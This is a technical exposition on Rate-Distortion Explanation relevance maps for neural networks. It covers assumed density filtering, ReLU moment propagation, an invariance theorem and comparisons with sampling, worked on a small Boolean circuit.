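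With a score of 0.5, the network receives the midpoint between the variable's actual value and a random one. This differs from including the variable in the relevant set with a 50% chance. For example, consider the circuit at (1, 1, 1) with scores of 1 for x1, ½ for x2 and 0 for x3. Blending turns x2 into ½ or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 if the random x3 is 0, and equals the blended x2 if the random x3 is 1. The output is therefore ½ a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which gives a distortion of ½ · ¼ · (½)² = 1/32. If a coin flip decided whether to fix x2, the distortion would be the average of 1/8 (for x1 alone) and 0 (for x1 and x2), which is 1/16.

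Blending also changes the trade-off between rate and distortion. It multiplies a variable's standard deviation by 1 − s, and so its variance by (1 − s)². A score of ½ adds half as much to the rate as fixing the variable, but removes three quarters of its variance.

### The objective and the price of a variable

The original problem sets a hard limit on the distortion. RDE charges a price λ for each unit of rate instead:

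minimise D(s) + λ‖s‖₁, with every s_i between 0 and 1.

A linear classifier shows what the price does. Let Φ(x) = Σ w_i x_i, and suppose that the random values are independent, with variances v_i and means equal to the actual values x_i. The distortion is then ½ Σ w_i² v_i (1 − s_i)², and setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

s_i = max{0, 1 − λ/(w_i² v_i)}.

A variable whose influence w_i² v_i is at most λ gets a score of exactly zero, so the resulting maps are sparse. The others get scores that rise towards 1 as their influence grows.

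Some points on the rate-distortion curve are not optimal for any penalty λ per fixed variable. If we allow only whole sets on the circuit, the objective is 0.1875 with nothing fixed, 0.125 + λ with x1 fixed, and 2λ with x1 and x2 fixed. For x1 alone to give the lowest value, λ would have to be both below 0.0625 and above 0.125, so no λ selects the best single variable. The best choice changes from two variables to none as λ rises past 0.09375.

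RDE minimises the objective by projected gradient descent. Each step moves the scores slightly in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, then clips each score to the range [0, 1]. For a deep network, the objective can have several local minima, and the descent may stop at one that is not the global minimum.

### Why the output's mean and variance are enough

Each step needs the value of D(s) and its slopes. Write a for the original score Φ(x), Z for the random score Φ(y) and m for the mean of Z. Then a − Z = (a − m) + (m − Z). When we square this and take the expectation, the cross term 2(a − m)·E[m − Z] vanishes, because m − Z averages to zero. What remains is

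D(s) = ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½ Var[Φ(y)].

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far randomisation moves the score on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the score fluctuates. With nothing fixed on the circuit, the mean output is 5/8 and the variance is 5/8 · 3/8 = 15/64, so the distortion is ½ · 9/64 + ½ · 15/64 = 3/16, which matches the direct count.

We can therefore ignore the rest of the output's distribution. The mean and variance are easy to compute at the input. If n_i has mean m_i and variance v_i, then y_i has mean s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) m_i and variance (1 − s_i)² v_i. Propagating them through the network is harder.

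Waeldchen and colleagues mention the option of drawing new random inputs at every descent step, as is done when training networks. Macdonald and colleagues set sampling aside because it might be infeasible, depending on the number of inputs and the reference distribution. A single estimate is easier than this suggests, since a few hundred runs are enough for scores between 0 and 1. The better argument against sampling is that descent needs new slopes for every variable at every step, and sampling noise can hide the small differences between pixels. A formula for the mean and variance avoids this noise, although it may be systematically wrong.

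### Assumed density filtering before neural networks

The formula comes from assumed density filtering (ADF). In *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a 2001 paper that went online in 2013, Minka (2013) traces the name to control engineering, citing 1982 work by Maybeck. Researchers in statistics and artificial intelligence arrived at the same idea independently. In Minka's setting, observations arrive one at a time. After each one, ADF updates a probability distribution by Bayes' rule and replaces the result with a simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Minka notes that information discarded early may matter later. Minka's method, expectation propagation, makes several more passes to correct this.

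*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013; first published in 1998) used the idea to monitor systems with many interacting parts. After a few time steps, every part depends on every other, and the exact distribution over the system's states becomes too large to store. Boyen and Koller instead keep a simple distribution that treats groups of parts as independent. At each time step, they move this distribution forward, update it with any new observation, and approximate the result with a distribution of the same simple form.

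They also proved that the errors do not build up indefinitely, measuring error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Each random transition multiplies the divergence between the true and approximate distributions by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the smallest overlap between the next-step distributions of any two starting states. If γ is 0.2, an old error shrinks by at least a fifth at every step.

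This guarantee does not carry over to neural networks. Network layers are deterministic, so two inputs with different outputs have no overlap. That makes γ zero, and the bound no longer guarantees any contraction. Macdonald and Wäldchen therefore write in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) that nothing guarantees the quality of the ADF approximation after several layers.

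Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, applied ADF to deep ReLU networks, with layers in place of time steps. To estimate the uncertainty of a network's predictions, they assumed slight input noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and calculated how much the output would vary. RDE uses the same rules with much larger noise, since a variable with a score of 0 varies as much as the reference distribution does. When the noise is slight, most neurons stay either on or off, so their ReLUs act as linear functions and Gaussian inputs give Gaussian outputs. Large noise makes many neurons switch on and off, and their outputs are then not Gaussian, so Gast and Roth's good results are only weak evidence that the rules work well in RDE.

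### Why the nearest Gaussian has the same mean and variance

After each layer, ADF replaces the true distribution of the results with the nearest Gaussian in the sense of KL divergence. Let p be the true distribution of a neuron's output z, and q a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The divergence is

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(z)] − E_p[log q(z)].

Only the second term depends on q. Inserting the Gaussian density gives

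−E_p[log q(z)] = ½ log(2πv) + (Var_p[z] + (E_p[z] − m)²)/(2v).

The best m is the true mean E_p[z] for any v. With that choice, the slope in v is 1/(2v) − Var_p[z]/(2v²), which is zero when v equals the true variance. Finding the nearest Gaussian therefore requires only the mean and variance of p.

A ReLU outputs exactly 0 with positive probability, which no Gaussian does, so the divergence is infinite for every q. The term that depends on q is still finite, and choosing q to match the mean and variance still minimises it.

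### The rules for one layer

A linear step sends z to Wz + b. If z has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the result has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. These formulas are exact for any distribution, and a Gaussian stays Gaussian. If the entries of z are uncorrelated with standard deviations σ_j, the variance of output i is Σ_j W_ij² σ_j². Convolutions and average pooling are also linear, so the same formulas apply to them.

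For the ReLU, take one neuron whose input z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write z = μ + σt, where t is a standard normal variable with density f and cumulative distribution function F, and let η = μ/σ. The ReLU lets z through when t > −η and outputs 0 otherwise, so its mean output is

E[ϱ(z)] = ∫ (μ + σt) f(t) dt, taken from −η to ∞.

The integral of f over this range is F(η), by symmetry. The integral of t·f(t) is f(η), because the derivative of f(t) is −t·f(t). Hence

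E[ϱ(z)] = σ f(η) + μ F(η).

For the second moment we square μ + σt first. One new integral appears, that of t²·f(t), and integration by parts gives F(η) − η f(η) for it. Collecting terms,

E[ϱ(z)²] = μ²F(η) + 2μσ f(η) + σ²F(η) − μσ f(η) = (μ² + σ²) F(η) + μσ f(η).

The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. If μ is far above zero, F(η) is close to 1, f(η) is close to 0, and the ReLU leaves the mean and variance almost unchanged. If μ is far below zero, the output mean and variance are both close to 0. At μ = 0 the mean is 0.399σ and the variance is σ²(½ − 1/(2π)), or about 0.341σ². Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published these moments in 1999, and Gast and Roth took them from that work.

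The formulas printed in the original papers contain errors that matter when programming the rules. Macdonald and colleagues define σ as the diagonal of Σ, so it contains variances, but their ReLU formulas are correct only if σ is the standard deviation. With that reading, their diagonal rule for the linear step needs σ² where they print σ. Gast and Roth, who write v for the variance, print μ + v in the second moment where the derivation gives μ² + v.

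Variables with a score of 1 have σ = 0, so η involves a division by zero. The limit is still well defined, since the ReLU maps a value with no variance to max{0, μ}. Gast and Roth avoid the division in their code by adding 0.0001 to every variance.

### Ignoring correlations between neurons

The ReLU formulas apply to one neuron at a time. But neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so their outputs are correlated, and the result of the next linear step depends on those correlations. Macdonald and colleagues try two ways of handling them.

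The diagonal version treats all neurons in a layer as uncorrelated and passes on only their means and variances. This can make the variances it computes for the next layer too high or too low. Suppose two neurons always output the same random value, with variance v. Their difference has variance 0 and their sum has variance 4v, but the diagonal rule gives 2v for both. In a trained network, where many neurons respond to the same edge or patch of colour, such errors might partly cancel, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

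### Passing on one factor of the covariance matrix

The second version keeps an approximate covariance matrix. After a ReLU it uses

V[ϱ(z)] ≈ NΣN,

where N is a diagonal matrix with the entries F(η_i). Since F(η_i) is the probability that neuron i receives a positive input, the rule treats each ReLU as multiplication by its average slope. A neuron that is on half the time passes on half of every fluctuation.

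With this rule, the method can avoid storing the covariance matrix. Suppose the reference distribution's covariance is approximately QQᵀ, where Q has one row per input variable and only r columns. Each column is a pattern in which the inputs vary together. Scaling row i of Q by 1 − s_i gives a factor of the obfuscated input's covariance. A linear step turns Q into WQ, and a ReLU turns it into NQ. The variance of any neuron is the sum of the squares in its row, so the method can still calculate η for every neuron. At the output, Q is a single row of r numbers, and the sum of their squares is the variance used in the distortion formula. Macdonald and colleagues use r = 30 in experiments.

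NΣN underestimates the variance. At μ = 0, F(η) is ½ and the rule gives 0.25σ², while the exact value is 0.341σ². The relative error is larger for neurons that are usually off. If μ is two standard deviations below zero, the rule gives about 0.0005σ² and the exact value is 0.0057σ², eleven times as much. Such a neuron seldom fires, but when it does, its output is far from its average, and the average slope of 0.023 doesn't capture this variation.

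Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a series that explains the shortfall. Let M_i be neuron i's mean output as a function of its mean input μ_i, and let M_i^(k) be its k-th derivative. If the two inputs have correlation ρ, the exact covariance of the outputs is

Cov(ϱ(z_i), ϱ(z_j)) = Σ_k (ρ^k/k!) · σ_i^k M_i^(k) · σ_j^k M_j^(k), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

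The first derivative of M_i is F(η_i), so the first term is exactly the NΣN rule. For a variance, i equals j and ρ is 1, so every later term is a square divided by k! and cannot be negative. Keeping only the first term therefore always underestimates the variance. At μ = 0, the second term adds 0.080σ², which brings the total to 0.330σ².

The rule is more accurate for covariances between different neurons, because powers of ρ shrink the later terms. With ρ = 0.5, standard deviations of 1 and means between −5 and 5, Wright and colleagues found a largest error of 0.020 using only the first term and 0.0004 using four. Keeping NΣN for the covariances and using the exact ReLU formula for the variances would correct the variances, but the matrix would no longer be a product of two thin factors, so the saving in storage would be lost.

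Macdonald and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the covariances after a ReLU were thought to have no closed form. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, now give one:

E[ϱ(z_i)ϱ(z_j)] = μ_j σ_i f(η_i) F(ω_ji) + μ_i σ_j f(η_j) F(ω_ij) + σ_i σ_j (1 − ρ²) f₂ + (μ_i μ_j + ρσ_i σ_j) F₂,

where ω_ij = (η_i − ρη_j)/√(1 − ρ²), and f₂ and F₂ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, both evaluated at (η_i, η_j). Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. F₂ is itself an integral that software has to evaluate numerically, so whether this counts as a closed form is partly a matter of taste.

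For a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian reference distribution, this formula gives the exact mean and variance of the output, and therefore the exact distortion. Thompson and McCrory checked it on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells. The gap between their formula and a sampling estimate shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n rose from a thousand to a million, as expected if the formula is right and only the sampling is noisy. In deeper networks, the inputs to the second ReLU layer are no longer Gaussian, so the calculation is approximate again. A layer of 1,000 neurons also has 499,500 pairs, each requiring its own F₂.

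The Gaussian assumption may cause less error than the covariance shortcuts. Wright and colleagues passed means and full covariance matrices through networks with random weights and four or eight layers, using their series at each ReLU. On average, the output variance from 75,000 samples was 0.7% to 1.6% above their estimate. For a trained digit classifier, the gap was below 1% for each of the ten outputs. One likely reason is that each neuron sums many partly independent inputs, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to be close to Gaussian. These tests used a more accurate covariance than either version of RDE, so they do not show that RDE's estimates are equally close.

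### The whole procedure and its cost

1. Estimate the mean of the reference distribution from the training data, together with either the variances or a factor Q of the covariance matrix. This needs doing only once per dataset.
2. Run the network on x, record Φ(x), and give every variable the same starting score.
3. Compute the mean of each y_i from the scores. Multiply each variance by (1 − s_i)², or each row of Q by 1 − s_i.
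4. Apply the linear rule and then the ReLU rule in every layer. In the last layer apply only the linear rule.
5. Insert the output's mean and variance into D(s) = ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½ Var[Φ(y)], and add λ‖s‖₁.
6. Compute the slope of this total with respect to each score by automatic differentiation, the technique that also trains networks.
7. Move the scores a small step downhill and reset any that have left the range from 0 to 1.
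8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until the scores settle, and return them as the relevance map.

The linear rule accounts for most of the computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary run needs a million multiplications. Diagonal ADF needs two million, one million each for the means and the variances. The factor version with r = 30 needs 31 million. Computing WΣWᵀ with the full matrix Σ needs about two billion. Σ also has a million entries, compared with 30,000 in Q.

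The ReLU formulas and the slopes add more computation. Gast and Roth found that speed fell from 106 to 38 frames per second when they switched a network for estimating motion in video to diagonal ADF, so one ADF pass took nearly three times as long as an ordinary one. It still takes far less computation than several hundred sampled runs at every descent step.

### Diagonal ADF on the three-input circuit

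The circuit has two hidden layers, so it tests the repeated approximation as well as the single-layer formulas. The AND and NOT neurons in its first layer feed a third neuron, and the output is 1 minus that neuron's value. Since Φ(x) = 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), the distortion is half the third neuron's second moment.

When no inputs are fixed, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has mean ½ and variance ¼. ADF treats it as a Gaussian. The AND neuron's input, x1 + x2 − 1, then has mean 0 and variance ½, and the ReLU formulas give an output with mean 0.282 and variance 0.170. The NOT neuron's input has mean ½ and variance ¼, so η = 1, and its output has mean 0.542 and variance 0.188.

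The third neuron therefore receives a mean of 1 − 0.282 − 0.542 = 0.176 and a variance of 0.358. Its second moment after the ReLU is 0.280, so the estimated distortion is 0.140, compared with an exact value of 0.1875. For the output, ADF estimates a mean of 0.663 and a variance of 0.166, while the true values are 0.625 and 0.234.

The same calculation works for every set, with σ = 0 for the inputs held fixed. The last column of the table uses the NΣN rule and keeps all columns of Q.

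| Variables held at 1 | Exact distortion | Diagonal ADF | ADF with NΣN |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1875 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| x1 or x2 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| x3 | 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| x3 and one of the others | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.185 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions put the sets in the right order, except that they separate two sets that should be tied at zero. They show that fixing x3 makes things worse and that x1 and x2 together are almost enough.

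The distortion estimates are less reliable. Suppose we require the prediction to stay the same with probability at least 0.8, which corresponds to a distortion limit of 0.1. Diagonal ADF estimates a distortion of 0.075 for x1 alone, which is within the limit, but the true distortion is 0.125, so the prediction stays the same with probability only 0.75. ADF estimates can guide the search, but a claim about a particular δ needs to be checked separately by sampling.

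The error on this circuit comes entirely from treating the distributions as Gaussian. The diagonal assumption introduces no error, because the two first-layer neurons share no inputs and are therefore independent. The NOT neuron receives either 0 or 1, but the Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, both ½, is negative 16% of the time. When x1 and x2 are fixed, the third neuron never receives a positive value, but its Gaussian approximation has a mean of −0.542 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so it is positive about 11% of the time. This produces the spurious 0.004. Coin flips and sums of one or two terms are a hard case for the method, because they have too few terms for the central limit theorem to make them approximately Gaussian.

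### Running the descent on the circuit

At (1, 1, 1), ordinary slope-based attribution gave a blank map. The slopes of the ADF estimate are nonzero there because they reflect the network's behavior across a range of inputs. With every variable's score starting at 0.2, as in Macdonald and colleagues' experiments, the slope of the estimated distortion is −0.078 for x1 and x2 and +0.085 for x3. Raising either of the first two scores therefore lowers the estimated distortion, while raising the third increases it.

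With λ = 0.05, the descent raises the scores of x1 and x2 until a further increase would reduce the distortion by less than it adds to the rate term, and it lowers the score of x3 to zero. The final scores are about 0.77, 0.77 and 0, with an estimated distortion of 0.016. This explanation is correct in the sense that only the two relevant variables get high scores.

The value 0.77 has little meaning by itself. With λ = 0.03, the same two variables end at 0.85 for the same circuit and input. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) likewise write in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* that single values of a relevance map are often not meaningful and that the ordering is what matters. A variable with a score of 0 is not necessarily neutral. In the circuit, x3 counts against the prediction, but scores cannot go below zero, so it gets the same score as an input that the circuit ignores.

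The result also depends on the starting point. If all scores start at 0, the slopes for x1 and x2 are only −0.046, too small to outweigh the penalty of 0.05. The scores therefore stay at 0, giving an empty explanation and an objective of 0.140. If the scores start at 0.2, the same method reaches an objective of 0.093.

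## Why the Gaussian approximation cannot be made exact

If a neuron's input follows a standard Gaussian, the input is negative half the time and the ReLU outputs exactly 0. The rest of the time, the ReLU passes the input on unchanged. The output distribution is therefore a point mass of 0.5 at zero plus the positive half of the Gaussian. Assumed density filtering (ADF) replaces this distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean, 0.399, and standard deviation, 0.584. That Gaussian puts about 25% of its probability on negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

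The next layer can turn this into an error in the mean. If a second neuron multiplies the first neuron's output by −1 and applies its own ReLU, its input is never positive, so its output is always 0. ADF estimates a mean output of 0.086, because the impossible negative values become positive when multiplied by −1. If the final layer has a weight of 100, the estimate is off by 8.6.

Replacing the Gaussians with another practical family of distributions would not remove the need to approximate. If passing any member of a family through a layer of a ReLU network always gave another member, we could update the parameters exactly, layer by layer. Macdonald and Wäldchen proved that no practical family has this property.

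### The theorem

Here, a family of distributions is a rule that turns n parameters into a probability distribution over lists of d numbers. Gaussians over two variables have five parameters: two means, two variances and a covariance. Gaussians over the 784 pixels of a small greyscale picture have 308,504. A family is ReLU-invariant if every ReLU layer turns each member of the family into a member of the same family, whatever the layer's weights and biases. It is continuous if small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the distribution.

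According to the theorem, a continuous ReLU-invariant family with finitely many parameters must meet at least one of these conditions:

- d = 1, so each layer has only one neuron.
- Every distribution in the family has finite support, meaning that all its probability sits on finitely many points.
- The parametrisation is not locally Lipschitz.

A parametrisation is locally Lipschitz if, near any setting of the parameters, the distribution changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the parameters. Continuity alone allows the distribution to change infinitely steeply, as the square root does at zero. The theorem holds for every finite n, so a more flexible family with a million parameters fails too.

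### Bending a line until the parameters run out

A family that meets none of the three conditions contains a distribution in at least two dimensions that is spread over infinitely many points. The proof uses ReLU layers to turn this distribution into others that take more than n numbers to describe.

The first layer projects the distribution onto a line, keeping a coordinate that takes infinitely many values. For any m, we can cut this line into m intervals that each have positive probability. Further layers stretch or shrink the intervals to any chosen lengths. For example, the function x + wϱ(x − a) leaves points below a fixed and rescales the part of the line above a.

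The remaining layers bend the line into a chain of m straight segments. For two segments, they start with a vertical line from (0, 0) to (0, 2.41) with a joint at height 1.41. They rotate it clockwise by 45° and shift it left by 1, which puts the bottom end at (−1, 0), the joint at (0, 1) and the top at (0.71, 1.71). The ReLU then replaces negative coordinates with zero, which pushes the lower segment sideways onto the vertical axis and leaves the upper segment sloping, so the line bends at the joint. For more segments, the layers repeat these steps with a smaller angle, 90° divided by m, and each repetition adds a bend. Rotating and flattening shortens the segments that are still straight, so the earlier layers make them longer to compensate.

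The directions of the finished chain's segments are fixed, but their lengths can take any positive values. Setting the last length to 1 leaves m − 1 free lengths. Since the family is ReLU-invariant, it must contain a distribution for every choice of these lengths. Each segment has at least a fixed amount of probability, so a small change in the distribution can move the chain only slightly. The map from the n parameters to the m − 1 lengths is therefore locally Lipschitz as well.

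Such a map cannot raise the dimension; for instance, the image of a line cannot cover a square. Choosing m − 1 larger than n therefore gives a contradiction. For a family with five parameters, such as the Gaussians over two variables, a chain of seven segments is enough, because it has six free lengths.

### The families that do exist

Macdonald and Wäldchen also constructed an invariant family for each condition that violates the other two, so the theorem needs all three.

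With one neuron per layer, the network's function is either constant or has a single sloping stretch with a flat part on one or both sides. Three layers, with six weights and biases in total, can reproduce any such function. The family contains every distribution that these three-layer networks can produce from a fixed starting distribution on a bounded range. Adding another layer gives a function of the same kind, so the resulting distribution is still in the family.

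The finite-support family consists of N points with a probability attached to each. A layer moves the points without changing their probabilities. This amounts to sampling, where we run the network on N random inputs and keep the outputs. The only error comes from replacing the original distribution with N points at the start, whereas ADF can add a new error after every ReLU. Describing N points in d dimensions and their probabilities takes N(d + 1) numbers. For a picture of 784 pixels, 220 points take 172,700 numbers, fewer than a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

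The third family has a single parameter and works in any dimension. It uses space-filling curves, which are continuous curves that pass through every point of a square or a higher-dimensional cube. Joining such curves together makes it possible to encode all the weights and biases of a network of any depth in one real number. Each member of the family is the distribution that the encoded network produces from a fixed starting distribution. This is exact but useless in practice, because learning anything about the distribution still requires running the network.

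### What the theorem leaves open

Macdonald and Wäldchen conclude that their result justifies approximation schemes such as ADF. The result shows that a method must approximate if it stores a fixed number of well-behaved parameters and has to work on every ReLU network. But it gives no reason to choose Gaussians over another family, or ADF over sampling, which is one of the exceptions to the result.

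The theorem also gives no bound on ADF's error after many layers. The two-neuron example rules out any bound that doesn't depend on the weights, since increasing the final weight makes the error as large as we like. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a similar example with neurons that output only 0 or 1. The first layer produces 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron fires only above 3. That neuron never fires, but the matched Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 3 about 2% of the time.

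Kuang and Lin prove a bound for small input noise. They measure error by the largest difference in expected value over all test functions whose first four derivatives are bounded by 1. Halving the input's standard deviation reduces the bound on the error after any fixed number of layers by a factor of 16. For the simpler method of replacing the network with its tangent at the mean input, the error generally falls only by a factor of 4. The bound requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU, and its constant depends on the weights. It also gives little information about the error under the large noise in RDE.

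Efficient exact computation was already implausible, because computing a survival probability exactly is as hard as any problem in PP. The invariance theorem, which does not depend on any unproved conjecture, shows that a fixed number of well-behaved parameters is not enough for exactness even with unlimited computing time.

### Exact answers with a growing description

An exact description does exist if the number of parameters can grow with the network. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, and each region corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive neurons. Within a region, a Gaussian input gives part of a Gaussian as output. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) uses this to show that the output is a mixture of truncated Gaussians, and derives the exact probability of each region. The single neuron at the start of this section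 is the simplest case, with one region for negative inputs and one for positive inputs.

The probability of a region is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a particular pattern of signs, which software can compute by numerical integration. Chaudhari and Moura tested the formulas on a network with three hidden layers of four neurons. Its 12 neurons have 4,096 possible on/off patterns, few enough to list. The results agreed closely with estimates from a million random samples.

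Listing every pattern quickly becomes impossible. A digit classifier with three layers of 16 neurons has 2^48 of them, about 280 trillion, although many may never occur. For this network, Chaudhari and Moura treated the most predictable neurons as constant and listed patterns only for the others. When they fixed neurons whose probability of being on was above 0.9 or below 0.1, the listed patterns covered between 63% and 100% of the test images, depending on the digit. When they fixed all neurons except those with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, coverage fell to between 1% and 16%. A classifier for photographs has far more than 48 neurons, so this approach is a long way from replacing ADF in RDE.

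### Better means and covariances

A more practical improvement is to keep the Gaussian approximation and calculate its covariances correctly, using either the series of Wright and colleagues or the formula of Thompson and McCrory. Kuang and Lin also derived closed forms for ReLU and several other activation functions, and extended them to residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output.

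These calculations are much more accurate than earlier approximations. Wright and colleagues tested their method on the trained digit classifier alongside PL-DNN, a 2018 method that approximates the network by a simpler piecewise-linear one. Their method came within 1% of the sampled variances, whereas the sampled variances were 38% to 73% higher than PL-DNN's estimates, depending on the output.

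Kuang and Lin compared their method with older ones on 36 random networks, each with three levels of input noise. They measured the KL divergence from the Gaussian with the correct output mean and covariance. This measure suits RDE because the distortion depends only on the mean and variance. With large noise, the median divergence was about 340 times that of their method for the tangent approximation, and about 33 and 2,000 times for two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few carefully chosen inputs.

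They also found that treating neurons as uncorrelated, as diagonal ADF does, often makes the output variance too small. For a neuron that averages 100 copies of the same random value, the diagonal rule gives 1% of the true variance. In RDE, such an error would make a set of pixels look sufficient when the score still fluctuates a lot.

The tangent approximation does not always perform so badly. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, studied leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number where an ordinary ReLU outputs zero. They found that a suitable linear approximation of this function gave accurate output statistics even for large input noise. Their test network had learned a mathematical operator on polynomials, a very different task from classifying pictures. The error evidently depends a lot on the network, so a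 good result on one type of network is weak evidence about another.

### Sampling compared with propagation

Passing a full covariance matrix through a layer of n neurons takes about 2n³ multiplications, the same number as 2n ordinary runs. The fully connected test networks of Wright and colleagues had 100 neurons per layer, so one pass took about as much computation as running 200 samples. An estimate of the output variance from 200 samples typically has an error of about 10% if the output is close to Gaussian. The average error of propagation grew with depth, from 1.0% for four layers to 1.6% for eight, but propagation was still clearly the better choice for these networks.

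*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, gives the most detailed comparison. It estimates the mean output of fully connected networks with random weights and independent Gaussian inputs by tracking cumulants, a sequence of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they describe how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more of them takes more computation. The reference values for the comparison came from about 17 billion samples per network.

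On networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The mean squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K, where K is the highest order tracked. For covariance propagation K is 2, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the mean squared error and doubles the typical error. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. Propagation also did badly on narrow networks, where tracking higher cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. This is consistent with ADF's large errors on the three-input circuit, whose layers have only one or two neurons.

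One of these experiments is directly relevant to RDE. The covariance method of Wu and colleagues computes each neuron's variance with the exact ReLU formula and uses the NΣN rule only for covariances between different neurons. Its mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/n² as the width n grew. They also tried using NΣN for the variances, which is what RDE's low-rank version does, apart from the limit on rank. The error then stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. The terms that NΣN leaves out shrink with width only for covariances, because two different neurons in a wide random network have a correlation of about 1/√n.

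Wu and colleagues' simplest method tracks only the means and one average variance per layer, yet its error still shrank with width. They expect diagonal ADF, which keeps a separate variance for every neuron, to be more accurate. On wide random networks, RDE's diagonal version should therefore estimate the mean better than its low-rank version. This ranking may not hold for image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, training can make neurons correlated too, and the low-rank version is designed to capture such correlations.

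Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks. When they trained a small network using gradients of a propagated estimate, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling, and they suggest this may be because the weights were no longer random. RDE also uses gradients of a propagated estimate, through an already trained network. Propagation saves less computing time than expected from the number of arithmetic operations, because small steps outside the matrix multiplications take up most of the running time in Wu and colleagues' current code.

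Propagation has another advantage when the probability is tiny. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly miss, the relative error was under 30%. Checking a relevant set with δ very close to 1 is a similar task, since it requires estimating how rarely the prediction changes. Their result, too, is for random networks.

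RDE could adopt this only as far as memory allows. The covariance matrix of a 784-pixel picture has about 615,000 entries, which is easy to store. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its matrix has almost 23 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. For small pictures, RDE could replace NΣN with exact variances and full covariances without changing the rest of its procedure. For photographs, it would still need a compressed covariance matrix or sampling.

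RDE applies ADF to relevance attribution, but the experiments with the newer methods served other purposes. Wright and colleagues and Kuang and Lin worked on the effects of input noise and on Bayesian networks, and Wu and colleagues worked on training and rare events. Chaudhari and Moura come closest to attribution. They suggest using region probabilities to assess how likely a network is to apply a different linear function when sensitive input features change at random. This differs from the problem RDE addresses, because the linear function can change while the predicted class stays the same.

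## The first experiments: handwritten digits, photographs and a function with a known answer

An inaccurate estimate of the distortion can still rank the variables correctly, as it did on the three-input circuit. In 2019 Macdonald and colleagues tested Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) and seven older methods on networks that classify handwritten digits and colour photographs. They used a relevance-ordering test to compare the relevance maps. The test starts with a random input, restores the variables to their original values in order of relevance, and measures how quickly the original score returns.

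### Restoring an input variable by variable

The test needs only a relevance map and access to the classifier.

1. Sort the variables by relevance score, highest first, and break ties at random.
2. Draw a completely random input.
3. Put back the actual values of the first k variables in the order, run the classifier, and record half the squared difference from the original score.
4. Increase k and repeat until the whole input is back.
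5. Do the same with many random inputs and average the results for each k.

This gives a curve of distortion against the number of restored variables. The faster the curve falls, the better the map. For the three-input circuit at (1, 1, 1), we can read the curves off the earlier table of distortions.

| Order of restoring | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
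| random order | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.167 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |

The test uses only the order of a map's scores, so RDE (0.77, 0.77 and 0) and the Shapley values (7/24, 7/24 and −5/24) both get the top row. The slope-based heatmap was blank at this input, so its three scores tie. The test breaks the tie, and the heatmap gets the middle row on average.

Apart from sampling noise, each map's curve gives an upper bound on the rate-distortion function R(ε). If a curve first falls to ε after 40 variables, then some set of 40 variables achieves distortion ε, so R(ε) is at most 40. The lowest curve gives the best bound.

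Even the best order may not reach R(ε) for every ε, because each set in an order must contain the one before it. Take the function (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND at least two of x4 to x7), with every input equal to 1 and fair random bits as replacements. The best single variable is x3, which preserves the prediction with probability 49/64, compared with 43/64 for x1 or x2. The best pair is x1 and x2, which guarantees the prediction, while no pair containing x3 preserves it with probability above 29/32. So an order that starts with x3 is suboptimal at two variables, and any other order is suboptimal at one.

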